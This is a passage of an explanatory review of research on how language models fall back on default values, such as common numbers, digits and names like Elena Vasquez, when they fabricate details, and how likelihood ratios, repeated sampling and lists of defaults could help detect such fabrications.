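It is also possible to estimate how much of a batch is fabricated. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) estimates the AI-written share of peer reviews this way, because detectors are unreliable on single documents. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) uses the same method and writes the mixture as (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is the distribution of human text, Q is the distribution of AI text and α is the AI share. The method finds the α that makes the observed text most probable. For birthdays, P would describe true dates and Q fabricated ones. If July made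 up 9.2% of 10,000 birthdays, the estimate of α would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 36%.

None of this identifies the fabricated birthdays. Even after a successful test, each July birthday in the batch has only a 26% chance of being fabricated. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) shows that a test can sometimes reliably detect the presence of a few unusual values that no method could pick out individually. One of its simulations used a million random values from a standard normal distribution, with 1,000 of them replaced by values about two standard deviations higher on average. About 1,000 ordinary values and 150 raised ones would exceed a cut-off of 3.09. The ordinary count typically varies by only about 32, so an excess of 150 is obvious, but only about one in eight of the values above the cut-off is a raised one.

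### Combining default values with repeated sampling

Checking for common values can flag invented dates that semantic entropy misses. If a model always returns 1 January, semantic entropy is zero, but the date matches a known default. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that semantic entropy did about as well as guessing on errors that a model repeated in every sample. Checking for common values doesn't help when a model picks a new date at random for each answer, but semantic entropy is then high.

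Either kind of guessing can produce the same tally of wrong answers across people. Suppose 1 January makes up 5% of fabricated birthdays. The model might give that date a 5% probability for every unknown person. Its answers for each person would still vary widely, so repeated sampling would expose nearly all the fabrications and a list of defaults would add little. Or the model might return 1 January every time for one unknown person in twenty, and some other fixed date for each of the rest. Repeated sampling would then catch none of the fabrications, while the list would still catch 5%. A list also works on finished text when nobody can query the model that wrote it.

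Real output may contain both kinds of guess. In the following illustration, again with 20% of details fabricated, the shares are invented.

| Pattern over repeated samples | Share of fabricated | Share of true | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Same default value each time | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| Same other value each time | 10% | 89% | 0.11 | 3% |

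Repeated sampling alone would catch 60% of the fabrications here. Also flagging repeated defaults would raise this to 90%, while increasing the share of true details flagged only from 10% to 11%. Neither method could distinguish the remaining 10% of fabrications from well-remembered facts.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that taking logarithms turns the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition, which makes many clues easy to combine. But adding the logarithms of separate ratios assumes that the clues are independent among fabricated details and among true ones. Consistency and default values are not independent in the illustration, because all the default values are repeated consistently. Consistent answers have a ratio of 40% ÷ 90%, or 0.44, and default values have a ratio of 30. Multiplying them gives 13, but the correct ratio for a consistently repeated default is 30. A combined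 detector should therefore estimate the ratio for each combination of clues directly.

Estimating these ratios requires examples of known fabrications as well as true details. In a related result for an idealised setting, *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is as hard as identifying an unknown language from examples of its sentences. In the same setting, detection is always possible when labelled wrong examples are also available.

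The examples may also have to come from the model under test. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls, while models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Models also differ in their factual errors. Among questions on which Tan and colleagues found that one Qwen model repeated the same wrong answer every time, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

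A trial could test the theory using only the answers that a model repeats in every sample. If a list of default values can help catch fabrications that repeated sampling misses, those values should be more common among the wrong answers than among the right ones.

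## Controlled experiments comparing wrong answers with known right ones

A model that often answers "London" may be falling back on a common city, or it may just be getting questions about Londoners. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to know how often each value is right. Several groups have run such experiments with letters, digits, counts and names. Most of these experiments include all wrong answers, not just fabricated details.

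### Fallbacks set by training examples

Kang and colleagues tested whether they could choose a model's fallback distribution in advance. They defined the blind guess as the single set of answer probabilities that, when used for every question, gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. With cross-entropy loss, each answer's probability equals its frequency among those examples, as in the birthplace derivation. They hypothesized that a model learns this guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

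The researchers used Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter a low probability. They then fine-tuned two copies of the model. In the first copy's training data, the four letters were equally common as answers. In the second copy's training data, the answers to familiar questions were also split evenly among the four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

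On familiar new questions, both copies favoured the right letter. As questions became less familiar, the evenly trained copy moved toward 25% for each letter, while the other moved toward 50% each for B and C. Kang and colleagues plotted the results separately for each right answer, so an excess of questions whose answer was B or C can't explain the drift.

The experiment compares wrong answers with known right ones, but B and C are common only among the unfamiliar training examples. It supports the theory that fallbacks follow training frequencies but doesn't show which defaults an ordinary model has.

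It does give a simple example of the likelihood-ratio argument. Suppose 20% of the answers from the copy trained on B and C were guesses and the rest were learned, with the learned answers split evenly among A, B, C and D. B would make up half of the guesses and a quarter of the learned answers, a ratio of 2, so seeing a B would raise the probability that the answer was a guess from 20% to 33%. An A or a D would almost certainly not be a guess.

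Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of the model on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The first copy, trained on the true answer to every question, gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. The third copy's training data had the same number of "I don't know" labels, but they weren't tied to unfamiliar questions, and its answers didn't vary with familiarity. So the model learned to fall back on "I don't know" only when the training examples linked that answer to unfamiliar questions. The results only classify answers as correct, wrong or "I don't know", so they don't show whether the wrong answers leaned toward common names.

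In the reinforcement learning version, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. On unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed at random when abstaining also lost 3 points, and increasingly abstained when it lost none. Both behaviors fit the scoring, because a random guess among four letters earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3, or −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. When abstaining has no penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

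Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, also have fallbacks. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the reward model drifted toward rating every unfamiliar answer as correct, including false ones. A model trained on such scores could earn a high reward for a fabricated detail. In their later experiments on biographies and plot summaries, scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low.

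### Small digits in wrong calculations

Numbers in ordinary text tend to start with small digits. According to Benford's law, the chance that a number starts with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew in a 22.4-terabyte collection of text used to train open models. They then tested whether models overuse small digits even when those digits are no more likely to be right.

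Their benchmark has seven types of calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, solving a simple equation and finding the next term of a sequence, with more than 1,000 questions of each type. They built it so that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up 10% of the digits in the right answers. They therefore measure drift against a known distribution.

All the models Shao and colleagues tested overproduced small digits. In the output of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of all digits, while 8 and 9 were much too rare. The skew was stronger in the errors. For each wrong answer, they recorded the first digit that differed from the right answer, and in Mistral-7B these digits closely followed Benford's law, under which about 30% would be 1s. If the model picked wrong digits evenly, roughly 10 to 13% would be 1s, depending on which digits they replaced and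 whether they came at the start of a number.

These are calculation errors, not fabricated details. Even if invented figures had the same skew, the skew would be hard to use for detection. Many real figures, such as populations and economic data, also follow Benford's law, so about 30% of them start with a 1. Invented figures with the same distribution would look normal. The likelihood ratio for the digit 1, which is about 3 in the benchmark, could fall to about 1 for the leading digits of real statistics.

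Shao and colleagues traced the skew to the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. They scored each neuron in these layers by how strongly it favoured each digit. Across a whole model, the scores had a correlation of 0.949 with how often the ten digits appear in the training text. Small digits gained most of their advantage in the last layers.

To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers switched off the 0.01% that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. They tested four models on four types of calculation. The digit 1 became less common in all 16 combinations, and between 0.18% and 5.05% of the test questions changed from wrong to right.

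However, other answers changed from right to wrong. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 cases, fell in four and stayed the same in one, with changes between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points. On finding roots, for example, the pruning corrected 4.96% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, but accuracy fell by 0.80 points, so nearly 6% must have changed from right to wrong. In Mistral-7B's answers on the same task, the share of 1s fell from 21.64% to 10.70%, but accuracy stayed below 1%, so removing the skew mostly replaced one wrong digit with another.

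Shao and colleagues regard the corrected answers as evidence that the neurons contribute to errors, and a manual check showed that most of these answers had originally contained a wrong small digit. But almost any disturbance to a model will fix some answers and spoil others, so the small net gains are weak support. Shao and colleagues don't claim that the training text caused the skew, because they say establishing that would require controlled changes during training. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

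### Repeated numbers in visual puzzles

The digit experiment shows a mild lean spread over many answers. Much stronger defaults appear in *Hyperphantasia* (Sepehri, Tinaz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles for models that accept images. In one type of puzzle, the model sees a grid of numbered dots and a list of the dots to connect, and has to name the number that the lines would form. The benchmark has 100 of these puzzles at each of three levels, where the number has three, four or five digits. Some models gave the same answer repeatedly. The table shows their most frequent answers and how many times each appeared in 100 puzzles.

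| Model | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 (20) | 2023 (60) | 20235 (10) |
| Qwen VL 2.5 7B | 012 (32) | 0123 (26) | 01234 (18) |
| Qwen VL 2.5 32B | 888 (29) | 2023 (25) | 22222 or 2023 (17) |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 123 (50) | 0123 (25) | 12345 (22) |
| Molmo 7B | 170 or 161 (28) | 2300 or 2310 (25) | 272829 (32) |

Sepehri and colleagues drew the right numbers at random, so we can roughly compare these answers with the right ones, though the paper makes no formal comparison. A random four-digit number is 2023 about once in 10,000 puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave that answer 60 times in 100 and solved none of the four-digit puzzles, so all 60 were wrong. The likelihood ratio for 2023 is therefore in the thousands, and on these puzzles that answer would almost certainly be a guess.

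Many of the defaults look like familiar strings, such as counting sequences and a recent year, which are presumably common in training text. The answer 888 may have a different origin, since the puzzles imitate digital clock displays, where an 8 uses every segment. Others, such as 409 and 170, aren't obviously common anywhere. A list of defaults would need separate entries for each model and type of question, because no answer was universal and 2023 is usually a correct date in ordinary prose.

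The counts don't show whether repeated sampling would have revealed the guesses. The models answered each puzzle with the temperature set to zero, so even a slight preference for 2023 could have led them to give that year on puzzle after puzzle, as with the 1 January birthday.

Defaults can also disappear when a model can do the task. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 83 to 85% of these puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 96 to 98%, so they gave few wrong answers in which a default could appear.

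### Pictures that contradict the usual value

In the dot puzzles, the models fell back on numbers unrelated to the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested cases where the image itself suggests a wrong number. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were asked to count features in altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models recognised all the unaltered subjects and gave the right counts. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers, or about nine in ten of the wrong ones, were the usual value, such as two legs for a chicken.

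The pictures contained the information the models needed. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of image encoders, the parts of the models that process pictures, and it told altered animals from normal ones with 95.26% accuracy. Removing the background raised the models' counting accuracy to 38.14% and lowered the share of answers giving the usual value to 35.12%. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. These results suggest that recognising the subject leads the models to give its usual count, much as a surname can lead them to guess a birthplace.

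Vo and colleagues also tested the models on grids they had designed themselves, so the models could not have learned a usual value for them. The number of shapes in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models were right 22.44% of the time, and 56% of their errors matched the number that would have fit the pattern. So a model can fall back on a value that is common only within the prompt, and a list compiled from training text or from other questions would not contain that value.

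The study doesn't measure drift against how often each value is true. The usual value is wrong by design in every altered picture, so the benchmark can't show how often that value is right elsewhere. In ordinary photographs, almost every chicken has two legs, so the answer "two" would very likely be correct, but a detector calibrated on the altered pictures would treat it as a sign of error.

Vo and colleagues also ran each experiment five times, and average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. This is consistent with models repeating the same wrong count but doesn't prove it, because average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change.

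### When the right answers are common too

In many ordinary tests, a few values account for a large share of the right answers, so a model could score well just by guessing those. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this strategy works, in response to reports that even very small models solve many problems if they get enough attempts. In one report, a model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of the problems in MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions, with one attempt per problem, and 57% with 10,000 attempts.

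Their baseline ignores the question completely. It lists the answers in the benchmark's training set from most to least common and offers the first k of them for every problem. The measure is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the k answers is right. With 1,000 guesses on 128 MATH problems, the baseline covered 73%. Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, covered 97% with 1,000 samples. To show how much a model adds, Yona and colleagues divide its lead over the baseline by the most it could have gained:

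(model's coverage − baseline's coverage) ÷ (1 − baseline's coverage)

For Llama-3-70B this is 0.24 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.89. All models in the older Pythia family scored below zero, meaning that listing common answers worked better than sampling answers from the models. Yona and colleagues also inspected ten solutions in which the best Pythia model reached the right answer, and found wrong reasoning in nine.

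Much of the gain for stronger models came from the first few samples. Ten samples from Llama-3-70B followed by 990 common answers included the correct answer for 91% of the MATH problems. On EntityQuestions, which asks for facts about people, places and other entities, the baseline guessed common answers for each type of question. With enough attempts, it outperformed the models here too, and combining it with a few model samples worked even better.

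Part of that advantage arises because the baseline never repeats an answer, whereas a thousand samples from a model can include many repeats. The result therefore doesn't show that the models avoided common answers, or that their wrong guesses were unusually common. Yona and colleagues measured the distribution of right answers and did not test whether wrong ones drifted toward common values.

The distribution of right answers still matters for detection because the more often a value occurs among them, the lower its maximum likelihood ratio as evidence of an invented answer. Researchers who find many common values among wrong answers also need to count common values among right answers before they can call the difference drift.

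### Famous names and specific associations

For names, the best available comparison with a base rate is evidence against a simple drift toward common ones. Hu and colleagues built a test from Wikipedia profiles of scientists. They used a language model to find pairs of scientists with very similar profiles and to write a description that fitted both, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model under test had to choose between the two names based on the description. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning.

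They measured each scientist's fame by the page views, length and number of external links of the person's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 44.6 to 57.1% of the errors across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. A bias toward famous names would have raised the share among errors above 61.3%.

Both models were wrong less often when the wrong answer was the more famous scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, was wrong on 17.40% of these questions and 34.19% of the other questions. For DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning, the rates were 34.69% and 41.25%.

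This doesn't quite rule out an effect of fame, because models probably also have more information about famous people. The deciding fact is often something the wrong scientist did or didn't do, and a model can apply it more easily to somebody well documented. Error rates were lower in all eight settings when at least one of the pair was in the top 1% for fame. The extra information could be hiding a tendency to choose famous names, and a fairer test would compare questions on which the model has equal information about both people.

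Lack of knowledge explains few of the errors, however, because the models often had the relevant facts but didn't use them when comparing the two names. Hu and colleagues asked separately about the decisive fact for each scientist. Depending on the setting, the models answered both questions correctly in 36 to 80% of the comparisons they got wrong, and failed both in at most 5.5%. When the prompt included the two full profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings.

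To explain this, Hu and colleagues propose what they call a latent key-task model. A key is a feature of the prompt that suggests what the question is about, such as a name or a distance, and a task is the relation that the model then retrieves. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z is a sum over all pairs of key k and task t:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

The first factor is the weight the model assigns to a pair, and the second is the probability of the answer given that pair. Before the model processes the prompt, a pair's weight depends on how often its key and task occur together in the training text.

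They then simplify to two competing pairs, one leading to the right answer and one to a shortcut, and assume that the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative weights. The odds of the shortcut answer are then roughly

(frequency of shortcut pair ÷ frequency of right pair) × (certainty of shortcut answer ÷ certainty of right answer)

Suppose the shortcut pair appears 9,000 times in the training text and the right pair 1,000 times, and each leads to its answer with equal certainty. The odds then favor the wrong answer 9 to 1, so the model gives it about 90% of the time, even though the prompt rules it out.

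One of their example questions describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as possible answers. The phrase "special relativity" occurs so often with Einstein that a model may choose him despite the word "not". In another example, somebody asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this second type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

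The relevant frequency in this model is how often a name appears with a particular attribute, not how often the name appears overall. A little-known scientist can be the shortcut answer if the description mentions an institution or award that the training text often links to that person. Hu and colleagues therefore attribute the errors to specific associations between people and attributes, which would also explain how the wrong answer can be the less famous name.

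Hu and colleagues' explanation remains an interpretation, because they couldn't observe the weights inside the models or count pairings in the training text. Their formula also builds in much of its conclusion, because if the prompt can't change the relative weights, training frequency has to decide between the two pairs. They accept that strong evidence in a prompt can outweigh a shortcut, and that models may learn to separate two keys that often appear together.

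The drift measurement is sound for a choice between two names, since it compares errors with the base rate in the questions. But a model choosing between two names can't default to the name it generates most often, and Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude open-ended fabrication from their study. A model given no candidates might still tend to name famous people.

### Questions about things that don't exist

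Asking a model about something invented guarantees that it doesn't know the answer. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to list 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, an artist who doesn't exist, and asked similar questions about other made-up subjects. None of the Pythia models abstained. Those with fewer than a billion parameters made up about 15% of the items they listed, while larger ones made up over 30%. The smaller models more often repeated items already on their list.

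Ivgi and colleagues call both of these "fallback behaviors", a term for types of output, not a distribution over values. They found the same order within single lists on real topics. When asked for 25 items where at most 15 existed, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model almost always gave correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated itself. Raising the temperature reduced repetition but led to more invented items.

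That repetition happens within one answer, where any reader can see it, whereas a default value recurs across separate answers. The study counts invented items without recording whether they were common names or titles, so it doesn't measure drift. Long lists are also a poor test for defaults, because a model that avoids repeating itself can use its default value only once per list.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, instead asked four small open-weight models for single facts about invented subjects. They made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, such as the country of a landmark or the chief executive of a company, and recorded whether the models gave a specific answer or declined. The specific answers included the United States as the country of "Tedoso Hall", Scorpius as the constellation of the star "Bolo-03459", and Golan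 Vekstein as the chief executive of "Dalete Systems".

The United States and Scorpius are existing values that a model could give for many landmarks or stars, whereas Golan Vekstein appears to be a newly made name. Lu and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Inside a model, lists of numbers represent the subject and the answer. For some relations, a single formula of the form

answer = W × subject + b

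with the same W and b for every subject, gets close to the right answer's representation. They call such relations linear. The formula also returns something plausible for an invented subject, so a model can produce an answer without having learned anything about that subject.

To measure linearity, the researchers fitted the formula to real examples, then checked on held-out examples how much closer it brought the subject's representation to the answer's. The landmark and star relations scored 0.94 and 0.92, and the company relation scored 0.62. Across the 15 relations, the models made up more answers for the more linear ones, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 depending on the model. The correlations don't prove that the formula describes how the models answer.

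Invented subjects have no true values, so this experiment can't measure drift either. The frequency of "United States" as an answer might reflect a default, or it might be close to the real share of landmarks in that country. The experiment mainly measures whether a model answers, not which value it gives.

Lu and colleagues also collected 13,960 answers about real subjects that didn't match the recorded answer. In 80.9% of them, the answer was of a suitable type, such as a real country for a question about countries. Some errors clearly followed cues in the question. A model named Nike as the developer of the "iISO flash shoe", a fitting for camera flashes, and another answer named Salomon Menuhin as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. Nike is a common answer for shoes but an odd one for camera parts, so counting the most frequent manufacturers in photography would not predict that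 error.

The prompt strongly affected how readily the models declined to answer. When Lu and colleagues told models to answer only if they knew and otherwise to reply "I don't know", made-up answers fell to zero or nearly zero for most of them. But when Ivgi and colleagues told models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all the instruction-tuned models invented more. The tasks differed, since Lu and colleagues asked for a single fact and supplied an exact phrase for declining, while Ivgi and colleagues asked for a list.

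There is one hint that common answers encourage models to fabricate. Relations with a few dominant answers might be both more linear and easier to guess, so Lu and colleagues controlled for how concentrated the real answers were. One of their measures is the effective number of answers, calculated from the entropy of the answer distribution. For the birthplace split of 50%, 30% and 20%, it is about 2.8 rather than 3 because the three cities aren't equally common.

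Linearity still predicted made-up answers under five of the six controls. Under the sixth, which controlled only for the logarithm of the effective number, the link was no longer statistically significant. The results therefore can't fully separate the effect of linearity from the effect of having a few common answers available. If common answers do encourage fabrication, models will guess most readily on the kinds of question where common values are also often right, and where a common value is least useful for telling whether the model made the answer up.

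## Tests that ask models to invent names and numbers

When researchers ask a model for a random number or a made-up expert, every answer is invented, so they don't have to work out whether the model knew the correct one. They can also repeat the request hundreds of times to see which values come up most often. But the values a model invents on request may differ from those it invents to fill a gap in a factual answer.

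### Random numbers

Most studies of random numbers count a model's answers over repeated calls. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, instead calculated the probabilities directly for 18 families of open-weight models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and N. For each integer n, Ansari added up the probabilities of its standard spellings, such as "17" with and without a space in front:

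P(n) = Σ (product of the token probabilities) × P(the model then stops)

The last factor is needed because some models write 17 as "1" followed by "7". Without it, the probability of 1 would include answers of 17.

Ansari compared a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version in 15 cases. With N at 30, the tuned version was further from an even spread in every case. For Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, the total variation distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum possible. The tuned version gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. The table shows the most common favourites, counting each combination of model and prompt format separately.

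| Range | Favourite after tuning | Combinations sharing it | Favourite before tuning | Combinations sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 7 | 11 of 16 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 15 | 5 of 16 |
| 1–30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 17 | 6 of 16 |
| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 50 | 4 of 16 |

These results count against the idea that later training simply sharpens the pretrained distribution. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which never changes their order, so a model's most likely number should stay the same. With N at 30, it changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. Before tuning, Gemma-3-4b gave 17 slightly less often than a uniform choice would, and Qwen3-1.7B's most likely number switched from 17 to 15. Some of these changes may come from the prompts, because the pretrained models were given two worked examples and the tuned models were given a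 chat format. But the size of the shifts suggests that tuning can create a new default as well as strengthen an old one.

Tuned models almost never chose 1 or the top of the range. With N at 100, they also gave multiples of 10 almost no probability, whereas pretrained models gave them about 92% of what a uniform choice would. The tuned models' favourites seem closer to the numbers people give when asked for a random one than to the numbers most common in ordinary text, where 1 and round numbers are presumably frequent. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) cites a YouTube channel's survey of 200,000 people, in which numbers containing a 7 were popular and multiples of 10 were the least popular. Ansari looked to older psychology papers for human parallels and found none for the avoidance of round numbers, but this survey appears to be one.

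A model asked for a random number avoids round ones, but it might well choose a round number when it makes up the population of a village. A list of defaults from tests that ask for random numbers could therefore be useless for detecting invented statistics.

Ruling out a model's default answer doesn't make its next choice random. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, its favourite number from 1 to 100, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. From 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97% of calls, and when they ruled out 7, it chose 3 in 71%. Asking for several numbers at once hides the preference better. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that numbers given in sequences of ten were more evenly spread than single answers, though tuned models repeated numbers less often than chance would predict.

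There appears to be no comparable study of random dates, so the 1 January birthday remains an anecdote. The closest evidence is the forum post in which Qwen3 kept choosing Wednesday.

### Names for fictional characters

The blogger Voss reports in *AI Names* that Claude kept offering the surname "Voss" for characters, and at first suspected that it somehow had access to the blogger's identity. Voss then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, repeating the request 100 times for each of several descriptions. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

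| Character | Most frequent full name | Most frequent first name | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Marcus Chen (100) | Marcus (100) | 1.00 |
| Woman living in York | Eleanor Hartley (50) | Eleanor (100) | 0.30 |
| Spaceship pilot | Kira Voss (31) | Kira (66) | 0.15 |
| Plumber | Mario Castellano (17) | Frank (47) | 0.06 |

A few words in the prompt can therefore determine whether a model varies its answers or repeats a single one. If the model filled gaps in factual answers the same way, asking again would quickly expose the plumber's name as invented, because the model produced 46 different names for the plumber. Asking again would never expose the software developer's name, because the model would repeat "Marcus Chen". A list containing that name would catch it every time, but wouldn't help with the plumber.

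The names also depend more on associations than on general frequency. The model called 23 of the 100 plumbers Mario, presumably because of the plumber in Nintendo's video games. Mario is unlikely to be that common among real plumbers in English-speaking countries, and a tally of English first names wouldn't predict it.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026) ran a much larger test of fiction in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They used five slightly different prompts to ask four models for a story, running each prompt 1,000 times per model, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The 88.3% is less surprising because the researchers chose the 11 words for their high frequency in these same stories, but the individual rates are still far above those in human fiction. The next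 table compares each word's frequency per million words in the stories with its frequency in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking | Human novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
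| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |

The name "Mara" is about 20,000 times as frequent in the GPT stories as in the Gemini ones. Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between the models, which is fair for the lighthouse but not for the names.

The training data for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could check how often the 11 words appear in it. The words were rare in the pretraining text and appeared in only 3.9% of the stories used for later training. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency can't explain why the words dominate. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the lighthouse stories as a safe choice.

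Frequency may still affect which name becomes the default. In the stories used for later training, Elara appeared 108 times per million words, Elias 53 and Mara 22. The three names rank in the same order in OLMo's own stories, but with much larger gaps. Raising the training frequencies to a power of about 2.7 would roughly reproduce the ratios between them. Sharpening would produce this pattern, but three names are too few to test the idea, and other names may have been more frequent in the training stories without becoming defaults.

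"Elias" appeared in 50 of 272,600 stories that people posted on Reddit, so the share of stories containing the name is about 1,400 times as high among the model-written ones. This difference helps identify AI-written fiction, but it has no bearing on whether a name in a factual text is real, because human novelists invent their characters too.

### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Brzozowski and Chung studied the names that models give made-up experts, which are closer to the kind of detail that could mislead someone. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, nine versions of Claude and ten versions of GPT at temperature 1. One set of 30 prompts asked for a single expert, such as a fictional neuroscientist or the lead author of a fictional paper. A second set of 30 asked for two people, and a third asked for three. Not every model received every set.

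The most common name differed by model family. Gemini gave the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about a single expert, Claude Sonnet 4 gave Elena Vasquez in 66%, and the highest rate for Elara Voss in any GPT version was 23%. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the peak for Elena Vasquez as 67% and 73%.) These rates come from 30 different prompts, so they show how often a name recurs across prompts, not whether a model would repeat it if given the same prompt twice.

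Some names also came in pairs. When asked for two people, Gemini combined Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 combined Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 23%. Claude Opus 4 often added a third expert called Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo. The name Elara Voss was not regularly paired with any other name.

Brzozowski and Chung say that the pairs occur far more often than chance would predict, but their figures support a weaker claim. In Claude Sonnet 4's answers about two people, Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% and Marcus Chen in 30%. If the names were independent, they would appear together in 18%, not far below the observed 23%. Across all nine Claude versions, the pair appeared in 26 of 270 answers, compared with about 13 expected from the separate rates. The names seem to be linked, but some of the excess could be because certain prompts make both names more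 likely.

The rates fell across later versions of Claude, though not steadily.

| Claude version | Elena Vasquez when asked for one expert | Vasquez and Chen together when asked for two |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
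| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

With 30 prompts, each answer changes the rate by more than three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 49 to 81% for Sonnet 4's rate of 66%, and about 2 to 21% for a rate of 6%. The overall fall is therefore real, but many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to active suppression at each new release. They infer this from the falling rates and have no evidence about what Anthropic did in training. A change in the training data could have had the same effect without anybody targeting the names. Elena Vasquez had already replaced an older default, Elena Rodriguez, much as 37 replaced 42 when Jang and colleagues ruled out 42.

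Voss's counts are another reason for doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named Voss's software developer Marcus Chen 100 times out of 100, but it never produced that name in the single-expert test. The test's 30 prompts asked mostly for researchers, including a computer scientist and an AI researcher, so even a closely related request can miss a very strong default. The name's absence from the test therefore doesn't show that it was successfully suppressed.

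### Looking for the names in published text

Brzozowski and Chung then searched for the names online, on the theory that the names can reveal AI-generated pages. They found both Claude names in the search summaries of 460 of 515 pages, both Gemini names in 441 of 714, and Elara Voss in all 816 pages found for GPT. These high rates are weak evidence of accuracy, because the searches were for those same names. To measure precision, a researcher would have to sample pages containing a name and check how many of the people are real.

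Some pages show good evidence of fabrication apart from the names. A Canadian therapy clinic's site presented Elena Vasquez, Amara Okonkwo and Sarah Chen as staff, with portraits linked directly from a stock photo library. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that real people have these names, but say that in every case they document, they could find nobody with that name working in the stated field at the stated institution. A reader who found one of these names on a page would need to make the same check.

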